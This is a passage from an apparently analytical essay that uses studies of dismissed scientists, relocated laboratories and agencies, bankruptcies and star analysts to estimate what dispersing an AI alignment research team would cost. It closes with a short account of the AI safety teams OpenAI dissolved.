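A standard deviation here measures how widely output typically varied. Losing people was about four times as damaging at first, and only that damage lasted. Departments that had lost star scientists did much worse than the others.

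Departments suffered lasting damage even though the colleagues who stayed did not become less productive. A department can lose a great deal of output without losing any team-specific capital. Suppose ten chemists each write two papers a year and the government dismisses two of them. The department's output falls from 20 papers to 16, even if the remaining eight carry on as before. It will stay at 16 until somebody fills the two posts, and it will stay below 20 if the new people are less able than those dismissed.

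Universities were slow to fill the posts, partly for bureaucratic reasons. The government had formally retired the dismissed professors, and the German states did not want to pay a pension and a new salary for the same chair. A university could appoint a successor only if the dismissed professor gave up his pension rights. In late 1934 the physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister that 17 of 100 chairs were empty, when normal retirements would have left two or three vacant. The government could have filled the posts faster if it had made this a priority, although a scientist of Einstein's ability would still have been hard to replace.

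Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, link the quick recovery from bombing to the generic equipment of ordinary laboratories, which a university can buy on the open market. Specialised equipment may be much harder to replace. For alignment researchers who study unreleased models, access to those models is more like a unique instrument than ordinary laboratory equipment, and a pause might take away that access along with their colleagues.

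### Collaborators, colleagues and competitors

A person who leaves a research community can be one member's collaborator, another's colleague and a third's competitor. In *Which Peers Matter*, Borjas and Doran (2014) tried to separate these roles by examining the output of Soviet mathematicians who stayed behind when many others emigrated after 1992.

Borjas and Doran distinguish three kinds of closeness. Two mathematicians are close in "idea space" if they work on similar problems, in "geographic space" if they work in the same place, and in "collaboration space" if they write papers together. A specialist in differential equations in Moscow might see her coauthor emigrate, along with the algebraist from the next office and a rival in Novosibirsk who was working on the same equations. If she writes two fewer papers without her coauthor but two more because she no longer competes with her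 rival, her output stays the same, and a study that combined all three departures would find no effect.

Borjas and Doran found strong competitive effects in idea space, so mathematicians who remained benefited from having fewer people working on the same problems. Knowledge spilled over in collaboration space, when high-quality researchers worked directly with others on new results. Borjas and Doran do not claim a similar benefit from sharing a location. A VoxEU column on the findings recommends that policy debate focus on collaboration, if that is how good peers benefit researchers.

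This is close to what Waldinger found among German scientists of the 1930s. In both cases, able collaborators mattered and physical proximity counted for little. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies have different weaknesses. Soviet mathematicians chose to leave, so those who went may have differed from those who stayed in ambition or prospects, and their collaborators may have differed too. The scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany had no such choice. But colleagues who stayed in Germany could put themselves in danger by writing to them, a risk that a mathematician in Moscow did not face when writing to a former coauthor in Boston.

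The state that funded Soviet mathematics had collapsed, and the institutes that lost many people may have been the ones that could no longer pay them properly. That would make the loss of colleagues seem more harmful than it was. The lack of money is less likely to explain why competitors' departures helped.

The competitive effect may be compatible with the study of star life scientists, in which the coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost the most. Everyone in that analysis had collaborated with the star, and overlapping interests may make a scientist more valuable to collaborators but more of a threat to others. In the later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, outsiders published more in a star's subfield after the star died, which fits the Soviet result quite well.

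Less competition for money and posts might also have offset the loss of colleagues' advice for the scientists who stayed in Waldinger's departments. Waldinger found that promotions did not increase, which makes this less likely, but he could not measure every form of competition.

In a small field such as alignment research, the size of the competitive benefit would depend on what researchers compete for. If several teams want the same scarce jobs and computing time, closing one team leaves more for the others. Their extra output would then not show that the closed team had been useless.

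### What the émigrés did abroad

Other countries gained some of what Germany lost. The largest share of the dismissed physicists, chemists and mathematicians eventually settled in the United States, though many went first to other European countries, where they often found only temporary posts.

Emigrating was difficult. An account of the chemists' migration published by the Cato Institute describes unfriendly American consuls, a search for relatives who would provide affidavits, and antisemitism at the universities that might have hired them. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Persecution and Escape*, found that academics were more likely to escape if they knew more people who had emigrated in 1933 or 1934, and that these early émigrés drew others to the places where they had settled. Professional ties could therefore remain useful after colleagues had stopped working together.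 But Becker and colleagues also found that ties weakened with time, so an unused network will not last indefinitely.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, measured the émigré chemists' contribution to American invention. They chose chemistry because chemists patent a large part of what they invent, whereas much of the émigré physicists' work, including their work on the Manhattan Project, was secret. They compared how much American inventors patented in the émigrés' research fields and in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields after 1933, and according to an NBER summary it remained higher into the 1950s.

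Émigrés may have been more likely to reach the United States if they worked in fields already growing there. Moser and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not they reached America, and again found a substantial increase.

Moser and colleagues found that the increase came from newcomers whom the émigrés attracted to these fields, rather than from established American inventors becoming more productive. The established professors Waldinger studied were likewise little affected when distinguished colleagues left. The émigrés apparently passed on their knowledge mainly by drawing people into a subject, which takes years and requires students or colleagues who are free to move into it.

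The 31% is an increase in particular fields and does not measure the gain to science as a whole. Some of the newcomers to those fields would have invented something else if the émigrés had never come, and the figure doesn't account for what Germany lost. It also doesn't indicate what the émigrés would have achieved if they could have brought their old collaborators with them. It does show that scientists can be very valuable in a new place after losing their collaborators, if someone there employs them and lets them continue in their field.

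## Laboratories and research agencies that were relocated

The removal of asbestos from a Paris campus moved laboratories apart while their staff kept their jobs and equipment, so it is better evidence of the harm distance does by itself than the dismissals from German universities in 1933. A scientist dismissed then lost his post, his country and most of his collaborators at about the same time, and the effect of distance on his later career can't be separated from that of the other losses.

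### The asbestos removal at Jussieu

The Jussieu campus is home to the Université Pierre et Marie Curie, one of France's leading science universities. Its buildings contained a lot of asbestos, which the French government banned from public buildings after a 1996 report on the cancer risk. Between 1997 and 2014, a separate public body removed the asbestos section by section and relocated laboratories in five waves, often at short notice and with little regard for where their researchers wanted to go.

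Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used these moves as a natural experiment. He worked out which building each laboratory occupied in each year and matched the laboratories to 39,527 papers published between 1980 and 2010. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. He compared the change in these pairs' joint work with the change among pairs that the moves had neither brought together nor separated.

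He wanted to distinguish two reasons why neighbours collaborate. Proximity may reduce search costs, the trouble of finding a suitable partner, or execution costs, the trouble of meeting, coordinating and explaining complicated things once a project has begun. If search costs are the main obstacle, two laboratories that become neighbours should start to collaborate, but separating them later should do little harm because they already know each other. If execution costs are the main obstacle, separation should undo whatever proximity achieved.

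Proximity helped laboratories start working together. Catalini reports that sharing a building made two laboratories 3.5 times more likely to publish a joint paper in a given year. The increase was about 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4% across all pairs and years, so most neighbours still published nothing together. It began only two or more years after the move and came mainly from laboratories that had worked on different topics, which probably knew least about each other beforehand. Catalini also cites an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues (2017) put randomly chosen scientists in the same room for 90 minutes, which made them 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

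### What separation did to joint work

Catalini found no statistically significant change in collaboration after laboratories were separated, and his abstract states that separation "does not negatively affect collaboration". His estimates are too imprecise to support such a firm statement. One of his models uses only the 587 pairs that published together at least once, and its coefficient for separation is −0.452, with a standard error of 0.317. Converted to percentages, this gives

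best estimate: e^(−0.452) − 1 = −36%

95% confidence interval: from −66% to +18%

Separated laboratories may have lost a third of their joint papers, two thirds, or none. A second model, covering all pairs, gives a small increase that could equally be due to chance. In Catalini's graph of the years around the move, collaboration dips slightly and then recovers. He suggests that some pairs recovered while others did not.

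The laboratories' choice of partners is better evidence that established partnerships survived. While a laboratory was displaced, a smaller share of its work on campus involved other laboratories. Nearly all of this drop was in work with laboratories it had never worked with before, and work with earlier partners hardly changed, although this comparison is only descriptive.

Laboratories with similar topics may have been an exception. After separation, their chance of publishing together in a given year fell by about 2 percentage points. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the fall is smaller and less certain when Catalini measures similarity by the works the laboratories cited instead of by keywords. Catalini argues that the fall occurs because such laboratories already know about each other through conferences and journals, and some of their joint projects are worth doing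 only when meetings are easy. This result is the more worrying one for research teams, because their members usually work on similar topics too.

Separation also seems to have made joint work less successful. Pairs that published together in a given year wrote roughly 1.5 joint papers on average. The number of these papers in the most cited quarter of their field rose by 0.43 after the laboratories moved into the same building and fell by 0.34 after the laboratories were separated. Both changes are statistically significant at the 5% level.

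Catalini attributes this to the difficulty of carrying out joint projects at a distance. In his model, distant laboratories drop their weaker joint ideas because they are not worth the trouble, which should raise the average quality of the remaining papers. But they also put less effort into improving their good ideas, so fewer become outstanding. Alternatively, separated laboratories may have taken their best ideas to their new neighbours. In either case, counting joint papers would miss part of the loss.

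Quality fell mainly among laboratories that worked on different topics. After separation, their most cited joint paper of the year received about 36 fewer citations, while laboratories with similar topics showed no clear change. Catalini calls this result only suggestive. If it is right, distance most harms the quality of work that combines different skills, such as a project shared by a theorist and an engineer.

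### Drifting apart

Catalini also compared the works that two laboratories cited in papers they had not written together. His measure of similarity ranged from 0, for no citations in common, to 1, for identical citations, and the average was 0.17. Five or more years after becoming neighbours, laboratories were about 20% more similar. Separated laboratories gradually became less similar, even though they had been unusually similar just before the move.

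The economist Robert Solow, whom Catalini quotes, said he had expected to make a career in statistics and econometrics, but his office was close to Paul Samuelson's, and their regular conversations drew him towards economics.

This drift could matter more to a dispersed team than an immediate fall in joint papers. Former colleagues who have followed different literatures for five years can still phone each other, but they will have less in common and know less about what the other could contribute. But Catalini points out that laboratories that have drifted apart may have more novel ideas to combine if they meet again.

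### A few hundred metres

At Jussieu, the average distance between two laboratories was 170 metres, and the greatest that Catalini recorded was 449 metres, so separated partners could still have lunch together every day. If even these short distances reduced the number of highly cited papers, a move to another city might do considerably more harm, but Catalini's data can't show how much.

Each laboratory's own team, the people who worked together every day, also moved together. Catalini measured collaboration between laboratories, which produced only 6% of the papers. The laboratories did not publish less while they were displaced. They did more of their work internally, and Catalini suggests that their new neighbours may have suited them less well than the old ones. One scientist estimated that he had lost a year's progress over ten years because of the moves, while another, a theorist,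 lost a week.

The study therefore isolates the effect of distance well but provides little evidence about dispersal. Its best-supported finding is that proximity helps people find new partners. This finding fits the study of star scientists who died, in which coauthors at the star's institution did not lose more than other coauthors. It also suggests that alignment researchers who worked in the same building before a pause could keep some joint projects going afterwards, but would probably start fewer new ones.

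### Scientists who change university

A scientist who takes a job elsewhere moves much further than a laboratory at Jussieu did, and usually leaves the old group behind. In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2011) asked whether other people's use of a scientist's earlier work moves with the scientist. They followed 9,483 elite academic life scientists and counted citations to articles and patents that had appeared before the scientist changed institutions.

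Counting citations only to papers published before the move makes sense. A scientist may do better or worse research after moving, which would change how often people cite the new papers, but an article published three years before the move stays the same. If people at the new university start to cite it more, the most likely reason is that they have met its author.

Azoulay and colleagues found that after a scientist moved, citations to the scientist's work from others at the old location were "barely affected", while citations at the destination increased markedly. Published knowledge evidently does not leave with its author. The move seems to have increased total use of the work, and Azoulay and colleagues suggest that obstacles to changing jobs may therefore slow science down.

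Inventors, by contrast, made less use of a scientist's work, especially the scientist's patents, after the scientist left their area, Azoulay and colleagues found. They infer that companies may need more personal contact than academics do to benefit from a scientist's knowledge. That would make sense if an article gives other scientists most of what they need, while turning a discovery into a product requires details that nobody has written down.

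These scientists chose to move, and a university with a growing interest in a subject may both hire a leading specialist and cite more of the specialist's work. That could explain some of the increase at the destination. The finding about the place they left is less affected, since a university that had lost interest in the subject would have cited the work less, and academic citations there hardly changed.

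However, citations measure the use of finished work. They don't capture a colleague's ability to spot the flaw in a half-finished idea, so the study can't detect the loss of team-specific capital. It does suggest that published alignment research would remain useful to a team's former employer and could become better known at its members' new ones. But much of what such a team learns inside a company may be unpublished, and that knowledge probably behaves more like the knowledge behind a patent.

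### The move to Kansas City

In June 2019 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced it would move most posts at two research agencies from Washington to the Kansas City region, about 1,500 kilometres away. The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mainly economists, who study subjects such as food prices and farm trade. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards research and education grants, worth about $2 billion a year at the time of a later review. Staff had until 30 September, less than four months, to move or leave.

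The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the results in *Agency Relocations* (2022). The figures below come from that report and cover permanent full-time staff by federal fiscal year. Fiscal year 2019 ended on the day the move took effect.

| | ERS | NIFA |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of 2018 | 273 | 288 |
| Departures in 2018 (estimated) | 34 | 29 |
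| Departures in 2019 (estimated) | 121 | 157 |
| Staff in July 2020 | About 150 | About 150 |
| Staff in June 2022 | 285 | 323 |
| Share with two years' service or less, end of 2018 | 16% | 18% |
| Share with two years' service or less, end of 2021 | 66% | 79% |

Departures in 2019 equaled 44% of the previous year's staff at ERS and 55% at NIFA. They include ordinary turnover and transfers to other parts of the department, so not everyone who left did so to avoid moving to Kansas City. KFEQ (2019), a local radio station, reported that 214 of the 329 ERS posts funded by Congress, or 65%, were vacant that October. This figure is higher partly because ERS had fewer staff than funded posts even before the move.

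The figures for length of service are more revealing. Anyone who had been at ERS for more than two years at the end of the 2021 fiscal year must have joined before the move. There were 83 such people, so at most 30% of the 2018 staff were still there. At NIFA there were 51, or at most 18%. If people had left at random, the share of pairs of colleagues who both remained would have been roughly

ERS: 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%

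NIFA: 0.18 × 0.18 = 3%

People probably didn't leave at random, since close colleagues may have made the same choice, and many pairs had never worked together. Still, the calculation shows that an agency that keeps nearly a third of its people after mass resignations may keep less than a tenth of its partnerships.

### Reports, grants and new staff

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020. According to *Moving USDA research units from D.C. to K.C. made them less productive* (2023), a blog summary of GAO's findings, the number of journal articles fell by more than half. Shorter reports on the outlook for farm markets, which take about four weeks to prepare, continued at the usual rate because the law requires them and managers gave them priority.

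The number of economists at ERS fell 22%, from 165 at the end of the 2018 fiscal year to 129 at the end of 2020. The number of journal articles fell much more, so articles per economist seem to have dropped as well. Broken ties may be part of the reason, but there are other likely ones. By the end of 2020, more than half of the agency's staff had been there for two years or less, and an article can take up to two years to complete. The economists who stayed probably also had to spend more time on the outlook reports.

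NIFA's median time to process and fund a competitive grant also rose, from 205 days for proposals submitted in 2018 to 235 days for those submitted in 2019. NIFA was faster for proposals submitted in 2020 than in any of the previous five years. But it had increased its grants management specialists from 17 before the move to 30 by late 2020, which may explain the improvement better than anything the new staff had learned about working together.

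Seven of the eight budget staff at NIFA left in 2019. NIFA hired their replacements between September 2019 and March 2020, and five budget staff from another agency helped occasionally. By 31 March 2020, none of that year's 454 capacity grants, which support agricultural research at universities, had received a payment. In the three previous years, between 33% and 99% had received one by that date. But 98% of the 2020 grants had received a payment by the end of May, and the next year every grant received its first payment by the end of March.

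A team of strangers replaced an experienced team and was about two months late in its first year. But paying grants follows written rules, and formulas largely determine the recipients and amounts, so a new budget officer can look up most of what her predecessor knew. It would be much harder to look up which of an alignment team's abandoned ideas deserved another attempt.

Refilling the posts took longer than restoring the payments. Agri-Pulse, an agricultural news service, reported that ERS had 266 permanent employees and NIFA had 296 in January 2022. NIFA had therefore passed its 2018 level after a little over two years, while ERS did so by June 2022, after nearly three. Hiring was slow at first because too few managers were left to decide on candidates. In Federal News Network's *USDA has recovered from attrition, but new research staff is less diverse*, a GAO official credited faster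 hiring procedures, telework and jobs based outside Kansas City with helping the agencies recruit.

By the end of the 2021 fiscal year, the number of ERS research reports had returned to about its earlier level, though most of the staff had been there for two years or less. This is some evidence against a large and lasting loss of team-specific capital. But GAO counted reports and did not judge their quality, and former staff may have begun some of the reports published that year.

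Employees described losses that GAO's counts would not include. In February 2021, Kansas City's public radio station quoted one who said the work was two years behind (KCUR, 2021). Laura Dodson, an ERS economist and union officer, estimated that the agencies had lost "hundreds, if not thousands of staff years of expertise". Her union role gives her a reason to stress the damage, but her estimate is consistent with the figures on length of service.

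Dodson's complaint is mainly about person-specific and firm-specific knowledge, but the agencies' experience doesn't show how much of the damage came from losing that knowledge and how much from breaking up teams. Within a few months, experienced people resigned, posts stayed empty, and those who remained lost most of their colleagues. GAO had no comparison group of similar agencies that stayed in Washington. The pandemic makes the effects of the move even harder to isolate, because less than six months after it the department told staff to work from home as much as possible. The Kansas City case therefore gives a rough idea of the combined damage when an employer forces people to choose between moving and leaving, and of how long routine output takes to recover.

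Briefing documents prepared before the department chose Kansas City predicted that 65–75% of ERS staff would leave if the agency moved out of the Washington area. But the department's economic analysis assumed that nobody would leave. GAO noted in an April 2022 report that the department had relied on this assumption when it claimed the move would save taxpayers more than $300 million over 15 years.

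### The plans of 2025 and 2026

The department is now attempting a similar relocation on a much larger scale. In July 2025, Secretary of Agriculture Brooke Rollins ordered a reorganisation that would move more than half of its roughly 4,600 Washington-area employees to other parts of the country. Mondaq's *USDA Announces Relocation And Reorganization Measures For Food Safety And Research Functions* describes the research plans that followed in April 2026. More posts at ERS and NIFA will go to Kansas City, and some at the National Agricultural Statistics Service will go to St. Louis. The department will also close the Beltsville Agricultural Research Center in Maryland and move its research programmes to cities across the country, chosen from a list of 27.

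The statistics service, which has about 500 employees, gave its staff until 8 July 2026 to accept a transfer and until 21 September to report to their new offices. According to Federal News Network's *USDA employees facing relocation weigh whether to stay or go* (2026), the service offered a relocation incentive to those who agreed to stay for two years, and buyouts or early retirement to those who preferred to leave. In internal union surveys, most members said they would rather leave than move.

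In early July, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Unions sue to block USDA reorganization, arguing it’s a RIF in disguise* that unions had sued to block the USDA's reorganisation, which they consider a mass layoff in disguise. Later that month, Heckman (2026) reported in *As USDA relocation deadlines near, employees say questions remain unanswered* that the department was still sending relocation notices and that employees lacked important details about exemptions and moving costs.

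The department seems to have repeated its earlier mistake. In *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations*, Heckman and Newhouse (2026) reported in August that the department had not studied how many people would leave, although internal data showed it was preparing for significant turnover. GAO's *Department of Agriculture* (November 2026) likewise found little transparency about whether the department had analysed key issues before deciding to reorganise. GAO had made eight recommendations after the Kansas City move, including one on involving employees in such decisions, and still listed all eight as open when it last updated their status in March 2025.

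It is too early to measure any effect on research, since reports and articles can take two years to complete. The department's workforce had already fallen from about 91,000 in the 2025 fiscal year to about 71,000 by February 2026, so the effect of the moves will be hard to isolate. Beltsville will be the most useful case to follow, because its research groups face a choice that ERS economists did not. If a project's scientists all go to the same city, they will still work together but lose their neighbours, much as the laboratories at Jussieu did. If most of them resign, the project will move without the people who know how to run it.

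## Bankrupt firms and teams hired as a group

ERS economists who moved to Kansas City could keep their jobs and any teammates who also moved. Inventors whose employer goes bankrupt may lose their jobs whatever they choose, but they still have their skills, and another company can hire several of them at once. Recruiters call this a group hire or lift-out. Bankruptcy is therefore a fairly close parallel to a pause that ends an alignment team's work at its present employer.

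*Teams and Bankruptcy*, which Baghai and colleagues published in *The Review of Financial Studies* in 2024, is the main study of this topic. Most of the figures below come from their February 2024 working paper.

### Measuring dependence on a team

Baghai and colleagues matched American patents to bankruptcies between 1980 and 2015. They found 951 firms that had employed an active inventor in the three years before filing for bankruptcy, and followed about 12,000 of these inventors for up to ten years before and after. Each patent application names the inventor's employer, so the applications show roughly when people changed firms and who went with them. They compared these inventors with others whose employers had not yet gone bankrupt.

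For each inventor, they calculated

team dependence = patents shared with colleagues at the bankrupt firm ÷ all of the inventor's patents

using patents up to the year before the bankruptcy. An inventor with eight patents, six of them shared with colleagues, scores 0.75. The average was about 0.5.

The measure is simple, but it shows only how much an inventor worked with colleagues, not how long any partnership lasted. An inventor who shared four patents with one partner scores 1, and so does an inventor who shared four patents with four different people. The inventor deaths suggest that the length of a partnership matters a lot.

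To measure how often teams broke up, Baghai and colleagues identified the people with whom an inventor had shared patents four years earlier. They counted the team as intact if more than three quarters of those people still worked at the same firm. Their results imply that about 60% of teams were normally intact. Bankruptcy lowered a team's chance of being intact by 20 percentage points in the year of the filing and by 25 points in the year after.

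Team stability then returned to normal, but the old teams had not necessarily reunited. Six years after a bankruptcy, for example, the measure covers the people the inventor was working with two years after it. The recovery mainly shows that the new teams were about as stable as the old ones.

### What team-dependent inventors lost

Before the bankruptcy, inventors who shared all their patents with colleagues were slightly more productive than those who shared none. Afterwards, their patents fell by 6% and their citations per patent by 10%, relative to inventors who had shared none. The latter group had no clear loss.

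Baghai and colleagues found similar gaps when they compared only inventors from the same firm in the same year, so the firm's general decline can't explain them. Adjusting for length of service hardly changed the estimate, which suggests that the gaps don't arise because team-dependent inventors had been at the firm longer and had more firm-specific capital.

The 6% figure is probably much too low. Baghai and colleagues analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of patents, which lets them include years with no patents but understates percentage changes when the numbers are small. If an inventor drops from two patents a year to one, her output halves, but one plus her output falls by only a third, from 3 to 2. The inventors in the study averaged about three quarters of a patent a year, so the distortion is large.

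As a check on their method, Baghai and colleagues also ran a model on the plain number of patents. Its coefficient for a fully team-dependent inventor is −0.295, which gives

best estimate: e^(−0.295) − 1 = −26%

95% confidence interval: from −36% to −13%

They describe the results of this check as similar to their main results. The direction is the same, but the loss is several times larger.

They conclude that a bankruptcy does less harm than the death of a co-inventor, which reduced survivors' patents by about 9%, or 15% after eight years when weighted by citations. But by a simple count of patents, even an inventor of average team dependence lost about 14% after a bankruptcy, relative to someone who had worked alone. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since a bankruptcy may remove several partners rather than one. Still, the evidence that bankruptcy is milder is weaker than it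 first appears.

These estimates also exclude inventors after their last patent. Only 67% were still patenting two years after the bankruptcy, and 50% after five. At two years, fully team-dependent inventors were about 12 percentage points less likely to be patenting than those who had worked alone. Some inventors may have kept inventing without patenting, but Baghai and colleagues see no obvious reason why this would be more common among those who had worked in teams.

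Among inventors who continued patenting, the gap was widest two to four years after the bankruptcy and had mostly closed after five. Inventors whose co-inventor had died showed no such recovery. The difference may arise because former partners can work together again after a bankruptcy. But some of the inventors who suffered most had probably stopped patenting by then, which would make the recovery look better than it was.

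### Who moved together

Baghai and colleagues took every possible pair of inventors at each bankrupt firm, about 2.2 million in all, and checked whether both later moved to the same new employer. Only 1% did, mainly because most pairs had never worked together, and because two people who both stayed at a reorganised firm don't count as having moved.

Pairs with more joint patents were much more likely to move together. If two inventors have ten patents between them and two of those are joint, the model predicts about an 11% chance that they move to the same firm, compared with about 1% for a pair with no joint patents. The 11% figure is rough because very few pairs in the data had worked together that much. These results fit with inventor teams persisting across employers, but they also suggest that most collaborators did not find a new employer together.

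The outcome of the bankruptcy made a large difference. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating while it reorganises. Baghai and colleagues could determine the outcome of 526 Chapter 11 cases: 221 firms survived independently, 178 were liquidated, 91 were sold to an industrial buyer and 36 were sold to a financial buyer, such as a private equity fund.

The table compares inventors in different circumstances. The last column uses the logarithmic measure, so its figures can be compared with one another but understate the real percentages.

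| Circumstances | Change in the chance that the team was intact a year later | Additional change in patents for fully team-dependent inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Firm went into liquidation | −51 points | −9% |
| Any other outcome | −20 points | −4% |
| Industrial company bought the firm | −7 points | +4% |
| Any other outcome | −31 points | −6% |
| State strictly enforces non-compete clauses | −32 points | −7% |
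| State enforces them weakly or not at all | −15 points | −3% (not statistically significant) |

Output fell most where teams broke up most, as expected if team-specific capital were the cause. However, several of the differences between paired rows are significant only at the 10% level. The clearest difference, in patents after an industrial company bought the firm, is significant at the 1% level.

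Joint moves may also have protected the inventors' output, but the evidence for this is thin. In a 2019 version of the paper, Baghai and colleagues valued each patent by the stock market's reaction to it. They estimated that the value of a fully team-dependent inventor's patents fell by about 13% if none of the team moved together and rose by 3.6% if the whole team did. When they measured output by citations, the apparent benefit of moving together could have been due to chance. The 2024 working paper does not include this test among its main results.

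### Analysts who changed banks

Research by the management scholar Boris Groysberg and several colleagues suggests that securities analysts, who study companies and advise investors on their shares, cannot count on doing as well after moving to a rival firm. In IESE Insight, a business school publication, Groysberg describes a common belief that they are free agents who can take their talent with them.

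*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) studied 1,052 star analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. In the year after changing firm, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. For example, James Cunningham was Wall Street's top-ranked specialty chemicals analyst from 1983 to 1986, but dropped to third when he left F. Eberstadt for First Boston.

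Some of that decline might have happened anyway. An analyst ranked first can only stay there or fall, and people often attract offers after an unusually good year. Comparing stars who moved in different ways is more informative, because all of them had been doing well.

Groysberg and Nanda, in *Can They Take it With Them?*, made this comparison with data from the same period. The published version of *Can They Take It With Them?* gives these results:

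| Type of move | Decline in performance |
|---|---|
| Alone | Among the largest |
| To a firm with weaker capabilities | Among the largest |
| To a firm with equivalent capabilities | Lasted two years |
| To a firm with stronger capabilities | None that was statistically significant |
| With other members of the team | None that was statistically significant |

Across all the stars who moved, the decline lasted at least five years.

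The solo movers probably lost mostly team-specific capital, since stars who brought teammates had no clear loss. But stars who moved to stronger firms had no clear loss either, so a good employer may make up for missing teammates. The two groups may also overlap, because a bank that can afford a whole team is likely to be strong.

Teammates seem to matter most when the new employer doesn't already do similar work. In *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, Groysberg and Lee compared analysts hired to start a new activity with those hired to strengthen an existing one. The first group's performance fell in both the short and long term, while the second group's fell only in the short term. Analysts starting something new could preserve some of their performance by bringing colleagues. By the same reasoning, an alignment researcher who joins an established alignment group would need her old partners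 less than one who has to set up a company's first.

Groysberg and colleagues also found that after a firm hired a star, the group the star joined performed much worse and the firm's market value fell. Members of a dispersed team might likewise disrupt the teams they join, and a study that followed only the people who moved would not show this.

### Whether only the best teams move

Teams that move together may do well afterwards because they were already better, and Baghai and colleagues' results show that such selection occurs. A pair whose joint patents had averaged ten citations was about 2 percentage points more likely to move together than a pair with no joint patents, a large difference when the average chance is 1%. In the 2019 test of joint moves, they compared each inventor's output with her own earlier output, which removes lasting differences in ability but, as they acknowledge,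 not differences in prospects. A new employer may hire a whole team because it is about to make a breakthrough, in which case the inventors' output would have risen anyway.

The analysts who moved were not typical either. In a study of analysts who started their own businesses, Groysberg and Nanda found that stars were less likely than other analysts to move to another firm. A star who left may have had an unusual reason, such as a sense that her best years were over or a quarrel with her team, though those who left with their teammates had presumably not quarrelled with them.

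Selection also begins before a bankruptcy. *Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) used Swedish data to show that firms lose their most skilled workers as they approach bankruptcy. The bankruptcy study reduces this problem by including everyone who worked at the firm in any of the three years before the filing, even those who had already left. It also found no sign that weak inventors had caused the bankruptcies. Inventors at these firms averaged about 12 patents in their careers, compared with 7 for inventors who never went through a bankruptcy, and the results were similar at firms that spent little on research.

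The best evidence that selection is not the whole explanation comes from non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join or start a competing business. A team doesn't choose how strictly its state enforces them. Team-dependent inventors lost more in strict states, while inventors who had worked alone did no worse there. If good teams simply did well wherever their members ended up, a legal obstacle to moving together should have made little difference to them. However, states differ in many other ways, and the difference in outcomes is significant at the 5% level for citations per patent but only at the 10% level for patents.

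So moving together probably helps, but by less than a simple comparison of teams that moved with teams that scattered would suggest.

### What a group move requires

Hiring a whole team first requires an employer with enough money. Baghai and colleagues point out that few firms can afford it, and that a shock to an entire industry leaves a failing firm's rivals short of money too. The bankruptcies in their data were most common in the early 2000s and in 2009, when many potential employers were struggling. A pause that applied to every AI developer could cause the same problem.

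A team can also start its own company, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did, but a new company still needs investors. Groysberg and Nanda found that star analysts were more likely than others to start businesses, and that the stars' businesses were more likely to survive.

The law also has to allow the move. Teams broke up more often in states that enforce non-compete clauses strictly, and pairs there were about 3 percentage points less likely to move together, although the clauses could in principle hold a team together by keeping all its members at the reorganising firm. Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily free people from these clauses. The bankrupt company may keep or reject an employment contract, and even if it rejects one, a court can decide that the non-compete clause still applies. Florida is among the strictest states, while California does not enforce such clauses,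 which helps the many AI researchers who work there.

The members must also agree to go. They may want to live in different places, have partners with jobs, or own houses they can't sell. Suppose each of six researchers has an 80% chance of accepting an offer, whatever the others do. The chance that all six accept is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%

People are more willing to move if their colleagues are moving too, so an employer that recruits the whole group at once should do better than one that approaches each member separately. If five members of a six-person team move, 10 of the 15 ties between members survive, so a partial move is also valuable.

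Finally, a team needs the data, code and records it has produced, but its employer normally owns them, and people who leave can't simply take them. An industrial company that buys a bankrupt firm can acquire these materials along with the people who know how to use them. In a liquidation, by contrast, one company may buy the equipment while several others hire the inventors. Access to materials may partly explain why team-dependent inventors did so well after purchases by industrial companies, but the study can't separate this effect from the benefit of keeping the team together.

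An alignment team's materials include its experimental code, its logs of failed experiments, and any unreleased models it studies. Researchers who moved together without these materials would still know how to work with one another and would remember much of what had failed, but they would have to rebuild their tools.

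## AI safety teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI dissolved three teams with safety duties between May 2024 and February 2026. According to a newspaper report that the company disputes, it dissolved a fourth in July 2026. These teams did work much closer to alignment research than inventors or heart surgeons do, but their experience is harder to interpret because OpenAI keeps much of its research unpublished and nobody has a comparison group of similar teams that stayed together. Most members also moved to other jobs inside the company, where they could still talk to one another freely, so at first the disruption was milder than dispersal.

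| Team | Task | Size | Where members went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (July 2023 to May 2024) | Find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people | About 20 at first | Other research teams, and in many cases other employers soon after |
| AGI Readiness (to October 2024) | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI | Not published | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment (to February 2026) | Promote the company's mission of safe and beneficial AI | Six or seven | Other roles |
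| Safety teams merged into research (July 2026) | Make current models safe and test them for dangerous abilities | Not published | Same work under a new head |
| Preparedness (reported dissolved in July 2026, which OpenAI denies) | Assess catastrophic risks from models | Not published | Existing teams, divided by subject |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

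### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI within four years. The company also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then to the effort. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, led the work with Jan Leike, who already headed its alignment research. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027.

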